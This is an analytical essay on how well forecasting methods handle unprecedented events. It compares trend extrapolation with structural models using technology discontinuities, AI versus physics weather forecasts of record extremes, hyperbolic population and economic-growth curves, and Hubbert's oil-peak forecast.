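Knight observed that people often judge a prediction by the forecaster's past judgements, usually within "a more or less defined field". If that field is wide enough to include unprecedented events, a forecaster's good record could justify a probability even without a reference class or a theory.

Some forecasters do have real skill on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Machines now have this skill too. The ten best bots in Wilson's comparison statistically tied with the professionals in summer 2026, after trailing by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup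 for the first time, on questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. The advantage from historical frequencies should shrink when the event has no close precedent.

Forecasters have given low probabilities to AI achievements that then happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI has since solved one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level by then.

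A few such misses don't prove much, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. Alexander notes that different AI abilities tend to improve together, so several bad forecasts may amount to one mistake. Another possible explanation is that the strategy that usually wins, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works less well for AI than reasoning from a few big ideas. Forecasters can't correct the problem by always expecting faster change, because the tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

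The Forecasting Research Institute also used the tournament to test directly whether short-term accuracy is linked to views about long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, so selecting the most accurate participants wouldn't have favoured high or low estimates of extinction. This result is preliminary, because only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and many of those were about things that hardly changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, still lists the use of track records for long-range questions as an open problem.

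Forecasting skill can drop even when questions differ only slightly from familiar ones. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse when asked what would happen if some other event occurred first. Its researchers are now studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times, counting how often each outcome follows. These repeated games are rather like the hundred planets that Yudkowsky wished he could have observed, although their rules were written by programmers.

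## When past trends continue and when they break

A forecaster who combines methods still has to decide how far to trust each one. Extrapolation fails when the causes behind a trend change. A structural model can still work after such a change because it describes the causes, but it fails when nobody has good values for its inputs. This is why Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

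The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that extrapolation can work well in some situations but becomes harder if the forces behind a trend change substantially. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have agreed with that, but they differed over how often those forces change enough to matter and whether anyone can foresee the change.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper in which Robert Lucas objected to using statistical relationships in past data to predict the effects of a new policy. In the usual example, high inflation had often coincided with low unemployment, so a government might conclude that it could keep unemployment low by letting prices rise faster.

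Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2% and agree to a 2% pay rise. If prices actually rise by 5%, firms earn 5% more on each sale but pay only 2% more for labour, so they hire more people. Now suppose the government aims for 5% inflation every year. Workers come to expect it and ask for 5% more pay, so labour is no longer cheaper relative to prices and the extra hiring stops. The past relationship between higher inflation and more hiring was real, but it depended on workers not expecting the inflation.

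Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions, so they could work out how those decisions would change under a new policy. Yudkowsky similarly objects to extending a pattern past a change in its causes, but Lucas's example adds that people can break a trend by relying on it. Lucas's argument doesn't show how much a relationship will change. One that shifts only slightly may still give better forecasts than a detailed model with badly estimated parts.

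### How accurate a model has to be

A simple calculation illustrates how the two kinds of failure trade off. The numbers for the break are invented.

Take a technology whose cost follows Farmer and Lafond's random walk, with yearly shocks of standard deviation $K$. A forecaster who extends the trend estimates the growth rate from $m$ past changes, and this estimate has variance $K^2/m$. Suppose that, with probability $p$, the true growth rate shifts by $\delta$ on the day of the forecast and stays there. The forecaster doesn't know about the shift, so the mean squared error in their growth rate is

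$$\frac{K^2}{m}+p\,\delta^2$$

A second forecaster has a structural model that always shows correctly whether the break will happen and how large it will be. However, it estimates the underlying growth rate with a standard error of $s$, so its mean squared error is $s^2$. Both forecasters face the same random shocks in later years, and an error in the growth rate builds up equally fast for both. The model is therefore more accurate on average when

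$$s^2<\frac{K^2}{m}+p\,\delta^2$$

With $K=0.15$ and $m=15$, roughly the values used earlier for solar panels, the first term is 0.0015. If breaks never happen, the model has to estimate growth to within $\sqrt{0.0015}$, or about 0.04 a year. That is hard to do for a technology whose log cost changes by about −0.10 a year.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a break of 0.3. A break that large would turn solar's yearly price fall of 10% into a fall of 33%, or into a rise of 22%. The right-hand side becomes

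$$0.0015+0.2\times 0.3^2=0.0195$$

and the tolerable error rises to about 0.14. A model this crude often couldn't tell whether costs were falling at all in normal times, yet it would still do slightly better than the trend on average.

More than 90% of the trend's expected squared error now comes from the one case in five with a break. In the other four, the trend is far more accurate than the model. Someone who compared the two methods over a few decades without a break would correctly find the model nearly useless for that period. The choice also depends on how much a forecaster minds large errors. Squaring counts one huge miss as worse than many small ones, but a forecaster who only wants to be close most of the time should extend the trend.

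The calculation is generous to the model, because real models can be wrong about breaks. Suppose the model is wrong with probability $w$, either because it misses a real break or because it predicts one that never comes. If these mistakes are unrelated to the error in the growth rate, the condition becomes

$$s^2<\frac{K^2}{m}+(p-w)\,\delta^2$$

Extending a trend means predicting "no break" every time, which is wrong with probability $p$. A model's warnings are therefore useful only if the model is wrong less often than $p$. If $p$ is 0.2 and the model is wrong 10% of the time, the tolerable error falls from 0.14 to about 0.10. If the model catches every break but gives a false alarm in a quarter of the cases without a break, it is wrong 20% of the time, and the tolerable error is back to 0.04.

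False alarms matter even more when breaks are rare. If only 2% of forecasts encounter a break, the model has to be right about breaks more than 98% of the time before its warnings are better than no warnings. A forecaster can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving the break a probability instead of predicting it outright, but still needs a basis for that probability.

### How often progress jumps

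AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has tried to count sudden jumps in past technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the past trend predicted. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. At that rate, it would take 100 years to reach 800. If something reaches 800 after five years, it came 95 years early.

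The group's cases are not a fair sample because it was looking for jumps. It began with around ninety suggestions, many from members of the public (AI Impacts, 2019). It then found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, and concentrated on those that looked likely to contain a jump.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of a century or more that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events produced all of these jumps. The table uses the group's figures and the explanations in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*.

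| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had lasted about a month |
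| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
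| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 | A new class of ceramics |

Some of these jumps would have looked less sudden to someone plotting a different measure. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although aircraft had been improving for years. The Wright brothers' first aircraft was already about as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909. But no aircraft could make the crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, and by then aircraft were about four times as fast as ships.

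Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach a very high speed early to cross an ocean. Grace thinks that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, using a little physics to work out the speed required. Extrapolating the record for military payloads, which aircraft then held, would have missed it.

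Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance only below a certain temperature, show how a theory can mislead forecasters. Physicists understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found another that did so above 90. The record temperature had been rising by only 0.41 kelvin a year, so extending the trend would have failed too. But a forecaster relying on the theory would have been more confidently wrong, because the trend would at least have reached 90 kelvin eventually.

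On average, each trend had 0.001 of these large, clear jumps per year, which gives a 2% chance over a 20-year forecast. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it went looking for jumps. But the yearly rate is also biased downward, because some of the trends include thousands of years of slow change and sparse data, while most of the jumps came after 1800. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of these would pass a stricter test, which would leave 8% of the technologies.

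Counting jumps also requires deciding what the trend was. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of naval ships had been following a curve that kept getting steeper, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

### Jumps and breaks

A jump is not necessarily a break in the trend, because progress may return to its old pace afterwards or even stop. After the *Great Eastern*, nobody seems to have built a larger ship for about forty years. By contrast, after the ceramic superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

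Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump of some size. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider faster progress more likely than usual to follow.

The nearest thing to a base rate for breaks is the share of trends that broke, 15 out of 38. But that share counts breaks at any time in a trend's recorded history, and the sample was chosen for its jumps, so the chance that a given trend breaks in a given ten or twenty years must be much lower. The 20% in the calculation above is therefore probably too high for an ordinary technology.

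The size of a break is just as uncertain. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing, so $\delta$ was only about 0.01 a year. The maximum intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers, so $\delta$ was about 0.64. A forecaster could have ignored the break in book production for decades, but the old trend for light intensity was too low by a factor of nearly two after one year.

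Jumps were also more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. One rich or determined customer can pay for a very large ship, but can't as easily change the cost of a whole industry's output. Nuclear weapons far exceeded the trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to blow things up.

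One group found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, though for image recognition it had only two earlier years to compare. These findings give some support to extending cost curves, but a trend that has been smooth so far can still change. AI pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, sped up sharply in 2026.

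### Old forecasts, scored

Another way to test the methods is to check which old forecasts came true. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

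Expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This fits Szilard's search for a chain reaction, but it may also be because experts chose to predict events that were more likely to happen. The comparison can't rule this out because the methods were used on different questions.

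Forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early. But date errors can be measured only for events that have happened, which leaves out the most optimistic forecasts, those for things that never arrived. The even split therefore doesn't rule out the kind of optimism that Kahneman's curriculum team and the students showed.

Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, had led a larger project for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy, her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for its 2012 report and checked 1,055 of them against later events. Forecasts from numerical trends again did best, and accuracy again fell as the horizon lengthened. Six of the eight methods beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin. The team couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so most of the variation came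 from luck or from factors it hadn't recorded.

Forecast accuracy also varies by field of technology. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% were correct in computing and communications, but no more than 50% were correct in any of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues similarly found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data.

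Albright asks whether trends such as Moore's law made computing easier to predict. This is plausible, because someone who knows that chips will be a thousand times cheaper can work out many of the products that will become possible, even without a theory of chip-making. But the evidence comes from one field out of nine, with perhaps a dozen forecasts. Kahn and Wiener may also have understood computing better than agriculture.

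None of this is strong evidence about unprecedented events. The nine attributes included the technology's maturity but not whether the predicted event had any precedent, so nobody can score the unprecedented events separately. The sample probably contains few of them, because a forecast had to be specific to be scored, and specific forecasts tend to concern a known kind of machine reaching some level of performance or use. Quantitative methods have a further advantage in such a sample, because forecasters can apply them only to quantities that already exist.

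### Weather as a test

Weather forecasting provides a much larger test, in which two very different methods forecast the same days. A physics-based model starts from the present state of the atmosphere and uses the equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate what comes next. The newer method uses a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather to predict the next few hours from present conditions. The network then repeats this step, using each prediction as the next starting point.

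A learned weather model takes in conditions over the whole globe and can represent far more complicated relationships than a simple trend line can, possibly including some of those in the physicists' equations. But like trend extrapolation, it draws nearly everything it uses from past cases. It has no built-in law that must still hold when the weather goes beyond those cases.

Learned models now usually forecast ordinary weather better than physics models do, and they have also done very well on the paths of hurricanes. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) gives preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model misplaced storms by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares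 a DeepMind model with a stronger physics model, the European weather centre's. The DeepMind model forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared.

Forecasters have acted on results like these. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, the US National Hurricane Center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's, although many physics models showed a weaker storm on a different path, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. The centre's forecasters still blend several models. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre's operations chief told AFP that forecasts from individual models can change wildly from one run to the next.

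The evidence on storm strength is less clear. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes an analysis by a former branch chief at the centre, which found DeepMind's model best on both path and strength over the whole Atlantic season. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models underestimated the strongest winds in a storm, while the physics model's bias stayed below 10%. The two analyses measured different things, and a model can have the lowest average error over a season while still underestimating peak winds.

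### When the weather breaks a record

Forecasts of record-breaking weather are closer to the problem of forecasting unprecedented events. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values for each place and month from 1979 to 2017, the years on which most of the AI models had trained. Counting each small area and time separately, they found 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind in 2020 that fell outside those ranges.

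Over 2020 as a whole, most of the AI models forecast more accurately than the European centre's physics model. For record-breaking weather, however, the physics model was more accurate at almost every lead time, with its largest advantage at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme weather in the training data. The result appeared to clearly favour modelling mechanisms over extrapolating from patterns.

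Two papers from October 2026 show that the evidence from Zhang and colleagues' study was less clear-cut than it looked. Each AI model in the study gave a single forecast and was trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 or 42. The best forecast of the average is 40. If someone later looks only at days that reached 42, this forecast will seem two degrees too cool every time, even though nothing was wrong with it. The gap grows as they select more extreme days.

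This explains the shortfall better than it explains the physics model's lead, since a single physics run drawn from the same range of possibilities would also be too cool on average. Past weather is known only through imperfect reconstructions that differ slightly, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that the choice of reconstruction can change which model does better. When they repeated the comparison for 2020, the AI models did better on record temperatures against one reconstruction, and the physics model did better against another. For wind, the physics model had smaller errors on record-breaking cases whichever reconstruction they used.

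A fairer test runs each system many times and scores the probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2022 with two AI systems and the European centre's physics model. Three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics model's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physics model's runs, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems.

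These figures also depend partly on the choice of reconstruction. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, the improvement at three days was 10% and 7%. As with Fermi's pile, data helped to correct a theory's predictions when Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics runs with a simple statistical formula fitted to past errors, as many weather services do. This cut the share of records hotter than every run to between 9% and 16%, about as good as the AI systems, but improved the Brier score by only 14%.

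Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the old records. Four AI systems beat the physics model on record heat two days ahead by 18% to 34%, using a score that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. At two standard deviations past the record, their lead grew to between 55% and 62%. This larger lead is weak evidence against a cap on AI forecasts, because only 28 cases of heat got that far and most of the improvement came from giving less probability to extreme heat that never arrived. On those 28 cases, one of the best AI systems was 18% worse than the physics model on a score of the whole forecast. Results for wind were mixed.

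Learned models therefore do not necessarily fail as soon as a heat record is broken. But a local record may not be very new to a model trained on data from the whole world. A temperature London has never reached can be ordinary elsewhere, and the model may have learned from those places.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that removes this possibility. They trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample in which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this excluded roughly every hurricane of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms. They then tested the versions on 20 real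 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

All versions of the model were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and those winds are not unusual. But in the version trained without strong storms, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

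Another version of FourCastNet was trained without strong storms from the western Pacific but with those from other oceans. It did much better on Pacific storms, and for 3 of 13 it was about as good as the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, although their pressures were just as low, because different processes drive them. FourCastNet could therefore use similar storms from elsewhere, but only if the same processes drove them.

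That is close to Yudkowsky's point about reference classes. A forecaster who has never seen a certain kind of break in one technology may still learn from that kind of break in another. If nothing in the past had the same mechanism, forecasters get little warning from either the trend or comparisons with other technologies. FourCastNet is an older model that gives single forecasts, and newer systems might do better in the same experiment. Wessel and colleagues suggest more tests of this kind.

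Physics-based weather models are also unusually strong structural models. Their central equations are well established and apply to a Category 5 hurricane as much as to a drizzle, and satellites and weather stations keep correcting their starting conditions. Even so, learned models now forecast more accurately on most days. Someone modelling a new technology usually has neither the equations nor the measurements, which makes $s$ much larger and mistakes about breaks much more likely.

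## Choosing what to measure and which curve to fit

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose a quantity to plot and a type of curve to fit. Past data often settle neither choice, so forecasters need some theory to make them.

Suppose someone measures a quantity every ten years and gets 100, 110, 122, 135 and 150. An exponential, a logistic curve (which levels off) and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date) all pass within 2% of every measurement.

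| Year | Measured | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 109 |
| 20 | 122 | 122 | 124 | 120 |
| 30 | 135 | 136 | 136 | 133 |
| 40 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 80 | | 225 | 208 | 300 |
| 110 | | 305 | 251 | 1,200 |
| 120 | | 338 | 264 | infinite |

Here the exponential grows by about 1% a year, the logistic curve levels off at 400, and the hyperbola is $12{,}000/(120-t)$. More precise measurements would distinguish the three curves, but historical estimates of population or economic output are rarely accurate to 2%.

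The three curves are close relatives. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, sets out the equations behind them, which amount to

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=ry\pm sy^2$$

Without the squared term, growth is exponential. If the squared term is negative, $y$ levels off, and if it is positive, $y$ reaches infinity in a finite time. Keeping only the squared term gives the hyperbola in the table. For a population, a negative term means that people get in each other's way as their numbers rise, and a positive term means that they help each other. The squared term is tiny while $y$ is small, so its sign is hard to tell from early data.

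### How growth reaches infinity by a fixed date

If growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{y^2}{C}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{y}\right)=-\frac{1}{C}$$

The inverse, $1/y$, falls by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero, and at that moment $y$ is infinite. In the table, $C$ is 12,000, so the inverse falls from 0.01 by 1/12,000 a year and reaches zero after 120 years.

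Doubling times show the same thing. Whenever $y$ doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The quantity in the table takes 60 years to go from 100 to 200, then 30 years to reach 400, then 15 to reach 800, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 120 years.

No real population can become infinite, so the hyperbolic equation must fail before the date when it predicts an infinite population. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general equation for growth with positive feedback, using an approximation that breaks down as the population nears infinity.

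### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that the human population's growth rate rises with its size. They accepted that the logistic curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for a limited supply of food. But people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might improve everyone's chances.

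They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted

$$N=\frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

The fitted exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. It typically deviates from the data by about 7%. The curve reaches infinite population at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That date corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

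That Friday has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people in the world. The table compares the formula with the UN's estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 |

For three decades the forecast looked accurate, or if anything too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2000 the formula's estimate was 12% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

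Someone watching the growth rate instead of total population would have noticed the formula's failure much sooner. The formula implies a growth rate of $0.99/(2026.87-t)$, or 1.7% a year in 1968. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that actual growth peaked that year at 2.1% and has since fallen by half. From about 1980 on, the formula implied faster growth than the world has ever had, while actual growth was slowing. Total population took longer to fall below the curve because it had started above it, and because large generations born earlier were still having children. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists an article from as late as 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

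The formula's main omission was falling fertility. It assumed that more people would produce better technology, which would support more people. Technology did keep improving, but as families grew richer they had fewer children. Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for cutting the birth rate to about half, which they imagined would need a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Most of that decline happened without such a mechanism.

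There was evidence of this in 1960, but not in the series von Foerster and colleagues chose. Birth rates in Europe and North America had fallen a long way since the nineteenth century. The team used world totals to reduce the influence of local fluctuations and migration, which was sensible, but those totals also averaged the richer countries' experience with everyone else's.

The formula also fails when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. This was a good reason to limit the curve's range, but it came from their theory of what produced the curve and couldn't have come from the 24 data points alone.

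### More dates for infinity

Later authors have fitted similar curves to much the same history and reached different dates. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted that date as a change to a new kind of behaviour. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the date to about 2040 and found no clear departure from the curve so far, although the growth rate had been falling for four decades. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date near 2100 by raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17.

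A larger exponent can offset a later date, so the two are hard to estimate together. When Johansen and Sornette assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko considers these differences too small, given the scatter in the data, to rule out a simple hyperbola.

Yakovenko's own fit would reach infinity in 2030, but Yakovenko rounds off the top of the curve so that population peaks that year at 8.23 billion. The rounded curve matches three centuries of data well. It is also roughly symmetrical near the peak, so population falls back to 5.82 billion by 2062, a loss of about 75 million people a year. Roughly 60 million people now die each year and 130 million are born. For population to fall that fast, births would have to drop to about 5 million a year even if deaths rose to 80 million.

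Knowing that world population changes only through births and deaths is enough to reject that part of the curve, even without a full theory of fertility. The UN projects births and deaths separately and expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following its old curve after the 1960s, so a forecaster might extrapolate economic output instead. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly, using a steeper hyperbola with a squared denominator.

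David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, gave this kind of curve a much more careful treatment in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He modelled gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. Informally, the model is

$$\text{growth rate}=sY^{B}+\delta+\text{random shocks}$$

where $Y$ is output and $\delta$ is a constant rate of growth or decay. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If $B$ is positive, the growth rate rises with output and the economy can reach infinity. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the first term by about 1.46.

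Because of the shocks, the model gives a distribution of dates, with a median of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance of never reaching infinity is about one in $10^{69}$. That probability is calculated assuming the model's structure is correct, so it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is in the real world.

The dates also depend on which data go in:

| What Roodman fitted | Median date of infinity |
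|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BC, once a decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

He also fitted the model to output per person. In the typical simulation starting from 10,000 BC, output per person reaches infinity before 6600 BC. The model fits this series badly because output per person barely moved for thousands of years and then shot up.

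The year the data ends matters as much as the choice of series. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's method gives a median date of 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moves it 16 years later, to 2047. With another scholar's estimates of output up to 2000, the median is 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data from before each date. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from data up to 1700. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also high relative to the model's predictions, and those since 1990 have been low. The model makes the industrial revolution look like a small ripple on a graph, but it fails to predict either the revolution or the steadier growth that followed.

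He calls the exercise a "radically outside view", but its equation comes from growth theory. Suppose a simplified economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. If reinvestment also grows fourfold, from 1 unit of each input to 4, each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. The standard model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, for reasons outside the model, so steady growth is also a result of the modeller's assumptions.

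Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread, the flow of energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior limits production, and people change their behaviour as conditions change. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the model's explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinite projection as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could surge or crash. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a surge.

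*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke once richer families had fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same point about Roodman's curve, which depends on output increasing population. On this view, whether to extend the curve depends on whether something will restore the loop, such as machines that can do a researcher's job, and more data on ancient Rome wouldn't help settle that.

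### Hubbert's curve for oil

The geologist M. King Hubbert had a firmer basis for his curve in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), which was that oil forms far too slowly to replace what people use. Yearly production must therefore start at zero and eventually return to zero. The area under the curve is the total amount ever produced, which can't exceed what was in the ground.

This rules out an exponential that continues forever, but it doesn't determine the height, the shape or even the number of peaks. Hubbert gave the example of Illinois, where oil production peaked early in the twentieth century and declined for decades. It then rose to a higher peak in 1940, after prospectors began using seismographs to find oil under the glacial debris that covers most of the state.

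To draw a curve for the whole United States, Hubbert needed an estimate of the total recoverable oil. He started from another geologist's estimate of 110 billion barrels on land, raised it to 130 billion to allow for better recovery, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. With a total of 150 billion barrels, production would peak in about 1965. He also drew a curve for 200 billion, which peaked in about 1970. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* says he added the extra 50 billion arbitrarily, to allow for improving technology.

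Hubbert's famous success came from his second curve, since production peaked in 1970. He inferred from theory that there would be a peak, and from rapid growth that it would come soon. Americans had extracted half of all their oil to date in the previous 16 years, and at that pace another 50 billion barrels would delay the peak by only about five years. Whether he predicted 1965 or 1970 depended on the reserves he assumed.

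That figure couldn't have come from past production data alone. In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the energy consultant Alfred Cavallo refitted the logistic curve that Hubbert used in a 1962 version of the forecast. Totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels fitted the data almost equally well, with $r^2$, the share of variation a curve accounts for, between 0.995 and 0.999. The best fit was 150 billion, which put the peak in 1964, but Hubbert preferred 170 billion, in line with most experts' estimates. Cavallo also credits the forecast's success to stable markets, fast-growing demand and cheap imports, none of which appear in the equation.

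After 1970 production mostly declined, as Hubbert expected, though more slowly than a symmetrical curve would predict. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* puts his forecast peak at around 3 billion barrels a year. A logistic curve with that peak in 1970 and total production of 200 billion barrels falls to 2.8 million barrels a day by 2008, when actual production was about 5 million. Hubbert had warned that better recovery might slow the decline.

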